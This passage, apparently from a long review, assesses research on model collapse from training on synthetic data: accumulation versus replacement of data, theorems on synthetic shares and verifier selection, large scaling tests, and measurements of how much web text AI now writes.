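The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error under accumulation is at most 64% higher than that of the model trained only on real data, however many generations follow.

The difference comes from how much each new batch influences the fit. Under replacement, the newest batch is the whole training set, so its full random error is added to the errors the previous model already contained. Under accumulation, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the data, so it moves the fit a tenth as much as the first batch did. Since the formulas measure squared error, the tenth batch adds only a hundredth as much error as the first.

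The table gives an example with 10 input values, 111 data points per generation and a noise variance of 1, so s is 0.1. The middle column shows a compromise the researchers also analysed, in which the developer discards all earlier data but generates a synthetic set each time as large as the accumulated set would have been.

| Generation | Replacement | Only synthetic data, but more each time | Accumulation |
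|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.163 |
| Limit | None | None | 0.164 |

By generation 100, only 1% of the accumulated data is real, yet the error has almost stopped growing. The middle column shows that a larger dataset explains much of the improvement but not all of it, because the error still grows without limit when the old data is left out.

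Xu and colleagues show that error stays bounded in a chain of models trained only on synthetic data if the number of samples grows faster than linearly with the number of generations and the estimates are right on average. Biased estimates require even faster growth. In their simplest example, each model estimates the centre of a bell curve, and the developer doubles the sample each time. The final squared error is only twice that of the first model.

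Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of very simple children's stories. Each model then generated a dataset of the same size for training the next one. When the new data replaced the old, the loss rose with every generation for all models and settings, and by the eighth generation one model's output contained made-up words such as "possibilitant". When the new data was added to the old, the loss stayed the same or fell.

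The "real" data in this experiment was itself synthetic, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories. The comparison still works because the stories served as the original that later models had to match, but such uniform text has fewer rare facts and styles to lose than ordinary web text. Some of the fall in loss may also have come from longer training, since each model trained for one epoch and later models under accumulation therefore took more training steps than the first. Dataset size alone could not explain the advantage of accumulation. When the researchers replaced the stories with an equally large synthetic set, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

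A model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules gave a similar result over eight generations. When synthetic data replaced the earlier data, the model got much worse after the first round and then changed little. Its error stayed about the same when synthetic data accumulated alongside the earlier data.

The image results were less reassuring. The researchers trained variational autoencoders, an older type of image generator, on about 200,000 photographs of faces. Under replacement, the models eventually produced a single kind of face. Under accumulation, the error still rose, though much more slowly, and the faces lost details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention a study by Martínez and others, which found that a different image model trained on a much smaller dataset deteriorated quickly even under accumulation. They had no explanation for the difference.

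### Accumulation with a fixed budget

A practical drawback of accumulation is that the training set keeps growing. In the regression example, the hundredth model trains on a hundred times as much data as the first. A developer with a fixed amount of computation would have to train on a sample of the accumulated data, and the original human data would make up a smaller share of that sample with each new model.

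Kazdan and others tested this case by letting data accumulate but training each model on only a subset of it. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the loss on real data appeared to stabilise, although nobody had proved that it must do so. The objection has become more relevant since the accumulation experiments, because published training sets have not grown since 2025. But developers choose which text to keep and which to repeat, as the Beam developers did, rather than drawing a random sample.

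Theory gives a clearer answer if every generation includes some new human data. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, study a simplified language model that estimates how often each possible next word follows a given context. Each generation trains on n samples, of which a share α is fresh real data and the rest comes from the latest model. In the long run, the expected squared error is

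R = R₀/(1 − (1 − α)² × (n − 1)/n)

where R₀ is the error of the first model, trained on n real samples. For large n the formula gives these values:

| Share of fresh real data | Long-run error compared with the first model | Number of real samples that would give the same error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 0.75 × n |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 0.19 × n |
| 1% | 50 times | 0.02 × n |
| None | n times | 1 |

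Even 1% of fresh data limits the error to fifty times R₀. Because R₀ is proportional to 1/n, a model trained on a billion samples would still be as accurate as one trained on 20 million real ones. Its squared error would be about half that of a model trained only on the 10 million fresh samples in each generation. The synthetic data helps because it carries over what earlier models learned from their own real data.

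Bakshi and Chakraborty also show that if the share of real data stays above some minimum and the training sets grow without limit, the error eventually falls to zero. The real share can even shrink towards zero, provided it shrinks slowly enough and the training sets grow fast enough. The real samples don't need to be labelled as real. These results assume that each new batch of human data comes from the same distribution, but people's writing changes over time and may be influenced by AI.

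### Cases where models still collapse

Linear regression predicts outcomes for given inputs and doesn't generate whole examples, so the limit of π²/6 might not apply to generative models. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved a similar result for a broad class of generative models fitted by maximum likelihood. If each generation adds enough samples to the accumulated data, the models stay close to the true distribution even as the share of real data approaches zero. The number of samples needed per generation grows very slowly with the number of generations.

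Their proof assumes smoothness, which roughly means that a small change in a model's parameters makes only a small change in its output. They argue that neural networks mostly satisfy the proof's assumptions, at least approximately. They also construct models that break the smoothness assumption and collapse even when the developer keeps all the real data.

In one construction, the true data is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The models being fitted can also put some probability between 2 and 3, part of it in a spike that can be anywhere in that range and gets extremely thin as its weight increases. The first model is nearly perfect, but it wrongly gives the range between 2 and 3 a tiny probability. When it generates n samples, there is a fair chance that one of them lands there. The next fit places the spike on that point, because a very thin spike gives the point a very high probability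 density. To make the spike thin enough, the fit has to give it a lot of weight, so the second model is far from the truth. More data doesn't help, because for any n there is a family of models that fails in this way.

A second construction uses one family for all sample sizes. The number of generations before collapse increases with the sample size n, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly. Barzilai and Shamir call these examples artificial and think a smooth model is unlikely to behave this way. Still, the examples prove that keeping the old data does not always prevent collapse.

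In practice, developers also train on text from one another's models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means that the second trains on the first one's output. Sources of natural data are points that send data out but take none in. The paper defines a model as collapsed when its error is far higher than it would be with the same amount of natural data.

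Whether a model collapses depends on where its training data comes from. A model that trains only on its own output gets no natural data, directly or through other models, so it collapses. In one example, a second model that trains on both this model and a stable source collapses too, because it keeps taking in the first model's errors. A model can avoid collapse without training directly on natural data, as long as every model that supplies its data is connected to a stable source. This is consistent with distillation, in which developers successfully train small models on the output of larger ones. It also means that a developer can't judge the risk from its own practices alone.

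In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) consider the worst case. An opponent secretly chooses a language and shows a generator valid sentences from it, mixed with any of the generator's own earlier output, including its mistakes. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, it produces only valid sentences that it has not been shown. If a fixed number of examples is enough for every possible language, the replayed output makes no difference, because the generator can learn to ignore it. If the number may vary from language to language, there are collections of languages that a generator can master without replay but not with it. Filtering out a generator's earlier output is therefore useful in some cases and insufficient in others. The result gives little indication of how often models would fail on the ordinary web, where nobody chooses the text to make them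 fail.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Researchers could disagree about whether the same results showed collapse. In the Rice group's synthetic augmentation loop, the standard measure of distance between generated and real faces doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted this as a failure because the images were worse than the first model's. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

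Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Many papers gave no explicit definition, and some switched between several. The second column shows what Schaeffer and colleagues concluded about models trained on web data.

| What "collapse" means | How likely they think it is |
|---|---|
| A sudden and severe rise in average error | Unlikely |
| Any rise in average error compared with training on real data | No separate forecast |
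| Average error that grows without limit | Unlikely |
| Variety that shrinks towards nothing | Total loss is far too slow to matter; some loss of diversity is a real problem |
| A change in the scaling law, so that more data helps less | Possible, but the size is unknown |
| Whole categories of real data that vanish or blur together | Some loss expected; extent and speed unclear |
| Rare real data that vanishes | Some loss expected; extent and speed unclear |
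| Output that resembles nothing in the real data | No separate forecast |

They found this switching in the Nature work too. Its theorem about bell curves proves that the distance from the truth grows without limit. The distance grows because the centre of the curve drifts away, though a reader would naturally blame the vanishing variance. In the language experiment, the perplexity of later models levelled off, and they mostly produced text to which the first model would have assigned high probability. Shumailov and colleagues still called it collapse, partly because later models also produced some text that the first model would never produce.

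Schaeffer and colleagues used five assumptions to decide which scenarios were realistic: developers keep using more computation, more data and better data; synthetic text accumulates alongside human text; and the human share declines. They gave more weight to studies that matched these assumptions more closely. Schaeffer was also a lead author of the accumulation study, so the review is not neutral. The assumption that developers keep using more data has also become doubtful now that published training sets have stopped growing.

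Some of the disagreement disappears once researchers separate limiting the damage from preventing it. In *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), the Rice group calls the disorder mitigated if errors level off above the first model's, and prevented only if later models are at least as good as the first. By this standard, accumulation mitigates the disorder in the regression example but doesn't prevent it. Bakshi and Chakraborty likewise find that accumulation can't improve their models beyond the first without new information, which has to come from fresh human data or from a checker that can tell good output from bad.

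### How the prediction held up

The mathematical claim is correct. Models lose variety and drift from the truth if developers repeatedly replace their training data with the same amount of unchecked model output, and later work has confirmed this in many settings. The claim cannot be tested as a forecast about real models, because no major developer is known to have trained its models this way.

The broader warning was that models would get steadily worse as developers trained on their own and each other's output. Average performance has not declined in this way so far. OpenAI and Alibaba have both trained on output from their own earlier models, and the pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published fell sharply in 2026. But those losses are averages over a test set and would barely change if a model forgot a few thousand obscure facts, so the forecast of early collapse remains unresolved.

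Almost all of the forecast's force came from the assumption that new data replaces old data without increasing the total. Shumailov and colleagues did allow for other cases in their general formula, which has separate shares for the newest model's output, the previous generation's data and the original data. For their theorems, they set the last two shares to zero. (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, fixed a misprint that had set the wrong share to zero.)

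Developers have no reason to replace their existing data with model output. Common Crawl still offers its snapshots from before ChatGPT, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading laboratories have already collected their own copies of the older web. The diagram in the Nature article shows each model's output being added to the existing data, and its caption describes this as what happens on the internet. But the theorems and the more damaging of the two language experiments assumed that the output replaced the existing data.

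## The prediction that a small share of synthetic data would stop progress

In the experiments on repeated collapse, models degraded over several generations, and the damage was worst when researchers discarded the human data. In 2024 a group of theorists, most of them at Meta and New York University, argued that even a single round of training on a mixture of human and synthetic data could break the scaling laws, so that beyond some point more data would no longer improve a model. If so, developers could not protect their models by keeping the human data.

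### Losing the rare cases

*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) begins with a very simple learner that memorises its training data. The data are drawn from an infinite list of items, which could be facts or skills, and the item at rank i appears with a probability proportional to i^(−β), where β is greater than 1. The learner handles an item correctly if the item appeared in its training data and fails otherwise. With T samples of human data, its error falls roughly as T^(−(1 − 1/β)).

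Data from a model lacks the rarest items. Developers often generate text with settings that exclude improbable tokens, and the model never learned the items that were missing from its own training data. Suppose it produces only the k most common items. A new learner trained on T of its samples then has an error of about

error ≈ T^(−(1 − 1/β)) + k^(−(β − 1))

More samples shrink the term with T but not the term with k, which reflects how often the real world asks about items beyond rank k. The researchers used β = 3/2 and k = 1,000 in one of their simulations. With those values, and ignoring constant factors, the formulas give:

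| Samples | Human data only | Synthetic data only | 2% human, 98% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 32,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.004 |

With synthetic data alone, progress more or less stops after about k^β = 32,000 samples. A generator with no deliberate cutoff also causes a plateau. If it learned from T₀ human samples, it can reproduce only about the T₀^(1/β) most common items, and the second term becomes T₀^(−(1 − 1/β)). This is the generator's own error, so the new learner can approach that error but never get much below it.

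The last column contradicts the pessimistic reading of the paper. With 2% human data, the error levels off for a while, then starts falling again once the training set passes about k^β/0.02, or 1.6 million samples. From then on, the learner does as well as if it had trained on the human samples alone, so the synthetic data neither helps nor hurts. Earlier, it can help. Adding 31,000 synthetic samples to 1,000 human ones lowers the error from about 0.10 to about 0.06.

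Dohmatob and colleagues also fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on about 2.2 million Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each. The model saw the first 96 tokens of each passage and wrote the last 32, which became training data for the next model. Text from the first round was still somewhat useful, but much less so by the second. Mixing in a random 2% of the original passages greatly reduced the damage. The researchers nevertheless concluded that their work "signals the end of current neural scaling laws". That conclusion is hard to reconcile with how little human data it took to restore those laws.

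### A floor under the error

The recovery depends on each item having one right answer for the memorising learner, and on the synthetic data leaving out items without contradicting the human data about them. In ordinary text, many continuations are possible and a model can get their frequencies wrong. *A Tale of Tails* points out that the recovery can't hold in its pure form for such text, because a learner trained on a mixture of two distributions ends up some distance from either.

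*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by three of the same theorists and Arjun Subramonian, turned this observation into a theorem about regression. In the theorem's setup, real outcomes depend on the inputs through one set of weights, w₁, and synthetic outcomes depend on them through a slightly different set, w₂. The learner fits a single set of weights to all the data without knowing which points are synthetic. Its error is the usual error plus a term due to the synthetic data, and that term doesn't vanish as the training set grows.

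The simplest case shows why. If a share p of the data is synthetic and the inputs look alike in both parts, a learner with unlimited data settles on the weighted average

w = (1 − p) × w₁ + p × w₂

This differs from the true weights by p × (w₂ − w₁), so the squared error can't fall below

floor = p² × c²

where c² is the squared error of a learner trained only on synthetic data. The floor is above zero for any positive share, however small. The preprint's summary accordingly warned that as little as 1% synthetic data could lead to collapse, meaning that "larger and larger training sets do not enhance performance." In the published version, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) lowered the example to 1 part in 1,000.

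Neither 1% nor 0.1% has a special role in the theorem. The practical effect depends on the height of the error floor, which is tiny for a small share of synthetic data because the share is squared. In the earlier regression example with 10 inputs and a noise variance of 1, c² is 0.1 if the generator is the model fitted to just 111 real data points. The ordinary error from limited data is about 10/T.

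| Synthetic share | Floor | Training-set size at which ordinary error falls to the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 100 |
| 10% | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.00001 | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 0.0000001 | 100 million |

The term "collapse" overstates the effect of a small share of synthetic data. Even a poor generator that supplies 1% of the data makes little difference until the learner has about a million samples, 9,000 times as many as the generator had.

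The theorists also asked whether larger models would suffer more. They represented a neural network by a regression on random combinations of the inputs and varied the number of combinations to change the model's size. Larger models could make the damage worse, up to the point where a model has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. Beyond that point, larger models may reduce the damage but can't remove it. For a very large dataset, reaching that point can take far more parameters than is practical.

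In their language experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, on simple children's stories. Adding synthetic stories made the loss fall more slowly as the training set grew. They expected the loss to level off eventually, but the experiment didn't go far enough to show this. Improvement would also slow if synthetic stories were merely less informative than human ones, so the result is weak evidence that the loss would stop falling permanently.

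### The largest direct test

The best evidence against the forecast also comes from Meta, in a study by Kang and colleagues dated October 2025. It covered more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 1 billion to 200 billion tokens. Mistral 7B, an open model, generated the synthetic text, both rephrased and textbook-style. The human text was unfiltered English from Common Crawl.

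In the main experiments, synthetic text made up none, a third, two thirds or all of the training data. The researchers measured loss on Wikipedia articles and on 14 kinds of English text from The Pile. They then fitted scaling laws and tested them on larger runs. For models with 1 billion parameters, laws fitted on up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion to within about 0.4%.

| Training data | As data grows (1 billion parameters) | As models grow (50 billion tokens) |
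|---|---|---|
| All rephrased | No clear gain over web text | Projected to fall behind web text |
| One third rephrased | Reaches the same loss as web text 5 to 10 times faster at large budgets | Better than web text |
| Two thirds rephrased | About as good as one third | Slightly worse than one third |
| All textbook-style | Clearly worse than web text | No advantage over web text |
| One third textbook-style | Better than web text after about 20 billion tokens | Advantage seems to shrink |
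| Two thirds textbook-style | Worse than web text | Worse than one third |

Kang and colleagues trained about 400 more models to test the small shares that the theorem warned about. They varied the synthetic share over ten values, including 0.5%, 1% and 2%, for models of up to 1 billion parameters trained on up to 50 billion tokens. For pages rephrased as polished prose, the best share was about 30% at every scale they tried. For pages rephrased as questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% in small runs towards 30% in larger ones. For textbook-style text, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. The 30% figure is approximate because the nearest shares they tested were 20% and 50%.

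The researchers think textbook-style mixtures fit the pattern of collapse theory, which seems generous to the theory. A floor on error should do little harm in small runs and dominate in large ones, but textbook-style text did the most harm in small runs, and a one-third share became an advantage as the data grew. Mixtures with two thirds or more of this text clearly failed, which shows that it was poor training data for this test, but not that a small share halts progress.

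The results for larger models fit the theory better, because synthetic text was less useful to them. However, the projections run from 3 billion to 400 billion parameters with the data held at 50 billion tokens.

The fitted laws also estimate the loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters. This estimate was lower for every mixture than for web text alone, the opposite of what the theorem would suggest. These estimates deserve little weight, because the one for textbook-style text alone was also lower than the one for web text, even though textbook-style text performed poorly at every scale the researchers measured or projected.

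### Why the theorem and the test disagree

The theorem assumes that the real training data comes from exactly the distribution on which the model will be judged. Developers don't want a perfect imitation of raw web pages, and the Meta test didn't reward one. Its human data was unfiltered web text, while most of its test text came from more selective sources. Both kinds of training data therefore missed the target. If web text and synthetic text are each off by the same squared distance c² but in unrelated directions, a mixture with one third synthetic text is off by

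(2/3)² × c² + (1/3)² × c² = 0.56 × c²

A mixture can then work better than either kind of data alone. By the same argument, the benefit would probably be smaller with well-filtered web text, because rephrasing and filtering partly have the same effect.

The regression learner also has to give one answer for each input, so it averages conflicting sources. A language model can usually infer from context what kind of text it is processing. If 1% of documents are synthetic and a model learns the mixture perfectly, it still gives every human document at least 99% of the probability that a perfect model of human writing would. The extra loss is at most −ln(0.99), or about 0.01, for the whole document, which is 0.00001 per token in a document of 1,000 tokens. For a one-third share, the limit is about 0.0004 per token. A compute-optimal model trained on all 300 trillion tokens of Epoch AI's effective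 stock would still have about 0.023 per token of reducible loss. The permanent loss from synthetic data is therefore negligible, though real models have limited capacity and data, and bad synthetic text can waste both.

The type of synthetic data also matters. Rephrased text avoids much of the loss described in *A Tale of Tails* because its facts come from human pages, but textbook-style text lacks this protection. Kang and colleagues found that synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of words than Common Crawl. Common Crawl's word frequencies were also closest to those of the test sets, yet it didn't produce the best models. The better writing in the synthetic text more than made up for its narrower vocabulary.

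The gap between the generator and the truth doesn't predict the results either. The researchers had Llama 3 models of three sizes rephrase the same pages. Text from the 8-billion-parameter model was better than text from the 3-billion one, but the 70-billion model did no better than the 8-billion one and did worse on polished prose.

Later work suggests that the textbook result depended on how the data was generated and may not hold for all textbook-style data. In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) retrieved related documents, planned a table of contents and assembled the generated chapters into whole books. They tested the books in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Models trained on the books scored 1.17 points higher than models trained on separate rephrasings of documents from the same pool. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the generated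 books also worked better than human-written ones. These tests don't overturn the Meta result, because they covered a different stage of training.

The theorem is sound, but the forecast that a small share of synthetic data would stop progress has failed at every scale researchers have tested directly. The Meta experiments stopped at 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens and one round of training, and they measured loss, not reasoning or factual accuracy. A frontier run could in principle reach a floor that these runs didn't, but the arithmetic above gives little reason to expect one that matters.

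### Selecting the good outputs

Four months before *Strong Model Collapse*, largely the same group published a remedy in *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024). The remedy is based on the idea that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one.

They trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix, from 200,000 solved examples. Its standard answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it kept 50 candidate answers, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices. The candidate it gave the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2%, so the model often produced a correct answer without ranking it first.

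Their theorem concerns questions with two possible answers. Let p now be the share of synthetic answers that are wrong. A verifier keeps a right answer with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. Among the answers it keeps, right ones outnumber wrong ones if (1 − p) × φ > p × ψ, which is the same as

p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the kept answers becomes perfect if the generator's error rate is below this threshold, and learns the exact opposite of the truth if it is above. Without selection, the threshold is 50%. A verifier that keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 75%, so a generator that is wrong 70% of the time could still train a perfect classifier. With limited data, accuracy falls gradually as the error rate rises, rather than all at once at the threshold.

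In the eigenvalue task, a new model trained on 10 million unselected answers did worse than the generator, though it had 50 times as many examples. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model beat the generator even when the verifier let through about half of the wrong answers.

Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on an eighth of a set of 307,000 news articles and had it summarise articles. They scored each summary by how many words it shared with the human-written one and kept the best eighth. Training on these gave a better model than training on all the human summaries, but the scoring itself required the human summaries. Without them, selection by a Llama 3 model that wrote better summaries was no better than random choice, while keeping the summaries to which Llama 2 assigned the highest probability did help. The researchers suggest that this method favoured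 articles that were easy to learn from. There were also new articles to choose among, so information still came from outside the model.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when a developer repeatedly generates synthetic data, selects from it and retrains. A verifier with a slightly wrong estimate of the truth accepts data points that lie close enough to that estimate. In regression, this selection makes the model's estimate less noisy but biases it towards the verifier's. With ever larger samples, the model's estimate converges to the verifier's. A stricter verifier speeds up the convergence but doesn't change the final estimate.

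For example, suppose the true value is 0, the first model's estimate is 1.0, the verifier's is −0.2, and each round halves the gap between the model's estimate and the verifier's. The model's estimates run 1.0, 0.4, 0.1, −0.05, −0.125 and so on towards −0.2. The squared error falls from 1 to 0.0025 in three rounds, then rises towards 0.04. The model still ends up far better than it began, but stopping after three rounds would give a better one. If the verifier's error were larger than the first model's, the model would end up worse than it began.

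Experiments with handwritten digits followed this pattern. An image generator that began with 500 real images improved over 40 rounds when a strong verifier kept only the most realistic tenth of its output. It reached 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. But the verifier had learned from those 60,000 images, so the generator benefited from them indirectly. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. When Yi and colleagues repeated the cycle 15 times with a small language model that summarised news, its scores rose and then levelled off. Without selection, the scores fluctuated around the starting point but did not collapse.

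A program that runs code or checks a sum has very little bias of this kind, so developers can repeat the cycle many times for code and arithmetic. A model that judges essays favors some kinds of writing and misses some faults, and the theory predicts that later models will do the same.

Selection may not always be necessary. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026), Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the Rice image experiments, had small pretrained models generate text without a prompt, then fine-tuned them on about 5 million tokens of the unchecked output. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, improved at reasoning, mathematics and code, while the same amount of ordinary text brought little or no such gain. It improved most with its own text, less with text from a larger model of the same generation, and less still with text from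 a newer and stronger Qwen model. A small Llama model also trained this way improved only on some multiple-choice tests and got worse at code.

The researchers think that this training brings out abilities a model already has, which would explain why the benefit depends on which model wrote the text and which was trained on it. This explanation also suggests that the possible improvement is small. When Qwen was trained on the most varied text, its score on school mathematics problems rose sharply at first and then fell back towards its starting level.

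## The prediction that AI text would take over the web and spoil it for training

From the early 2020s on, commentators predicted that AI text would spread until it made up nearly all of the web, and that the web would then be unfit for training. Researchers who generate synthetic data on purpose can leave it out if it does harm, but developers who train on web pages have less control because many pages now contain unlabelled AI text.

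### Where the 90% figure came from

The most often repeated figure comes from *Facing reality?*, a 2022 report on deepfakes by Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol wrote that, by experts' estimates, as much as 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026. It gave no data or method for this figure, and its footnote cites only *Deepfakes*, a 2020 book by the author and consultant Nina Schick.

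Other accounts of Schick's forecast differ from Europol's. According to *Nina Schick*, a speaker biography from the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, her book predicted over 90% by 2030. In an undated article, *We need to talk about data*, Schick wrote that some experts expected 90% of online video to be synthetic within five to seven years, and conceded that this might be ambitious. In an April 2021 interview, *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she said some experts she had talked to expected up to 90% of audiovisual content to be synthetic by the end of the decade.

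Europol may have arrived at 2026 by adding five to seven years to the book's publication date, but this is a guess. Every version of the prediction that gives a source attributes it to unnamed experts, and Schick's own two versions are about video or audiovisual content, not text. None of these accounts suggests that the experts had measured anything.

In January 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Schick brought the date forward. She told Yahoo Finance that AI might generate 90% of online content by 2025, as PetaPixel's *90% of Online Content Could be Generated by AI by 2025* (2023) reported. At a trade-show panel the same month, she qualified this by saying the content would be AI-generated "at least in part", according to RightsTech's *CES* (2023). Europol's definition was also loose, since it included media that AI had only manipulated, which could cover a photograph sharpened by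 a phone's software.

These qualifications soon disappeared. The headline of Harrison's *Experts*, an article about the Europol report, changed "may" to "will". In September 2026, an article from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2026), still used the forecast as a benchmark and at one point gave its figure as 92%.

### An early worry about training

The worry about AI text in training data is older than most measurements of AI text. Commenters on Epoch AI's 2022 forecast predicted that language models would fill the web with text and that later models would train on it. One argued that even good AI text might permanently fix models in the styles and interests of the 2010s and 2020s.

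The same reader mentioned a precedent from machine translation. Developers of translation software look for web pages that exist in two languages, because a model can learn from the matching sentences. As Google Translate improved, website owners began to publish its output as their foreign-language pages. Developers then collected these pages as human translations and had to work hard to screen them out.

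Another commenter replied that developers could train a classifier to remove AI text that was bad and easy to recognise, and that any AI text nobody could tell from human text must be good enough to train on. Others objected that text can be poor and still hard to recognise, for example when it is fluent but wrong, and the commenter later withdrew the argument. The distinction is still useful because the damage depends on how much AI text is both poor and hard to recognise.

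### How much of the web is AI text?

Three recent studies produced estimates from 10% to 50%, mostly because they counted different things.

The lowest figure is for pages of any age. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) took a random sample of 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, dating from January 2021 to July 2026. It used Open Pangram, a model that scores each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and counted pages that scored 0.2 or more. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages reached that score. Many web pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages with a publication date after its release, 35% showed signs of AI authorship.

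In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) examined new pages directly, using 33 monthly samples from the Internet Archive from August 2022 to May 2025. They took the oldest stored copy of each page and ran the longest paragraph of each English page through Pangram's commercial detector if it had at least 100 words. The share of pages that AI had written or helped to write rose from about zero before ChatGPT to as much as 35% by mid-2025.

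The highest figure covers only articles. In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the search-marketing firm Graphite selected 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl, dated between January 2020 and March 2026. It ran each one through three detectors and averaged the shares that the detectors classed as mainly AI text. The average reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

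These numbers fit together reasonably well. Companies publish articles to attract visitors from search engines, and AI makes such articles very cheap, so one would expect them to contain more AI text than other new pages. The figure of 35% for dated pages probably leans the same way. Pew Research Center's methodology for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and that these are not a random subset. If they were typical, about a quarter of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot would have to be newer than ChatGPT to give 10% overall:

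25% × 35% + 75% × 1% ≈ 10%

The 1% allows for false positives on old pages. If more than a quarter of the web is that new, then new pages without a date, such as shop listings, contain less AI text than new pages that have one.

The share of AI text also varies by type of website. In the first half of 2026, Bestvater and colleagues' detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages and 4.6% of .org pages, but about 1% of .edu and .gov pages, which is no more than its false-alarm rate. A developer who favours university and government websites therefore still collects almost entirely human text.

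All of these studies also exclude pages with little or no text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which covers all 71 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026, required at least 500 characters of clean text, and only 58% of captured pages met that condition. A percentage for "the web" is therefore unclear unless the researcher says which pages it covers.

### What detector errors do to the figures

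A detector makes two kinds of error. It flags some human pages (call this rate f) and misses some AI pages (rate m). The true share follows from the reported one:

true share = (reported share − f)/(1 − m − f)

Researchers can estimate f well, because almost anything the detector flags on pages older than ChatGPT is a false alarm. It was about 1% for Open Pangram and between 1.4% and 1.8% for Graphite's three detectors. The miss rate is harder to measure. Graphite had three recent models write 2,000 articles each and found average miss rates below 2% for every detector, but it did not test drafts that a person had edited. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that many articles now mix human and AI writing. The last column of the table shows what would follow if detectors missed a fifth of AI text.

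| What the study counted | Reported | True share if the detector misses 2% | True share if it misses 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All English pages, July 2026 | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| Dated pages published since ChatGPT, July 2026 | 35% | 35% | 43% |
| New pages, mid-2025 | 35% | 36% | 44% |
| New articles, early 2026 | 50% | 50% | 62% |

Even a poor detector would not bring any of these figures close to 90%.

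Detectors are much less reliable on individual pages. Pew Research Center ran 62,370 pages through both Open Pangram and Pangram's commercial model, and the two agreed on 96% of them. Most of that agreement was on obviously human pages. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.61 out of a possible 1. If both models flagged about the same number of pages, each must have flagged more than a third of its pages without the other doing so. The totals are still close because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

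Undetected AI pages could also explain part of the plateau Graphite found, since newer models' text may be harder to detect. Graphite suspects that publishers cut back because AI articles do badly in search results, and UTS reports that Graphite found only 14% of the articles ranking in Google were AI-generated. Although the AI share of new articles has levelled off, the share among all pages keeps rising as new pages replace or join old ones. On .com sites, it rose from 6.6% in the second half of 2025 to 9.4% in the first half of 2026.

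### Do newer crawls train worse models?

The best public test of this prediction dates from 2024, when Hugging Face's *FineWeb* compared the 96 Common Crawl snapshots in its dataset. For each snapshot, it trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens and averaged their benchmark scores. Some snapshots produced clearly worse models than others, but the most recent ones, which should have contained the most AI text, were among the best.

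The team checked whether AI text had increased by counting words and phrases that ChatGPT overused at the time, such as "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their frequency was roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply. The team concluded that AI text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even help, but warned that the result might not hold for much larger training runs.

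The test was weaker than it looks because the snapshots contained little AI text. According to Bestvater and colleagues' figures, the detector flagged 3.8% of .com pages in the first half of 2024, and about one percentage point of that was false alarms. Such a small share could hardly have raised or lowered the scores much. The snapshots also differed in which sites Common Crawl had visited.

Counting telltale words would also work less well today. On pages published since ChatGPT, words that AI models favour almost doubled in frequency during 2023, but were about as common in early 2026 as in early 2024. Over the same two years, em dashes doubled in frequency and detectors flagged more and more pages. AI text had evidently lost some of its old telltale features and gained new ones, because of changes in the models or in how people used them.

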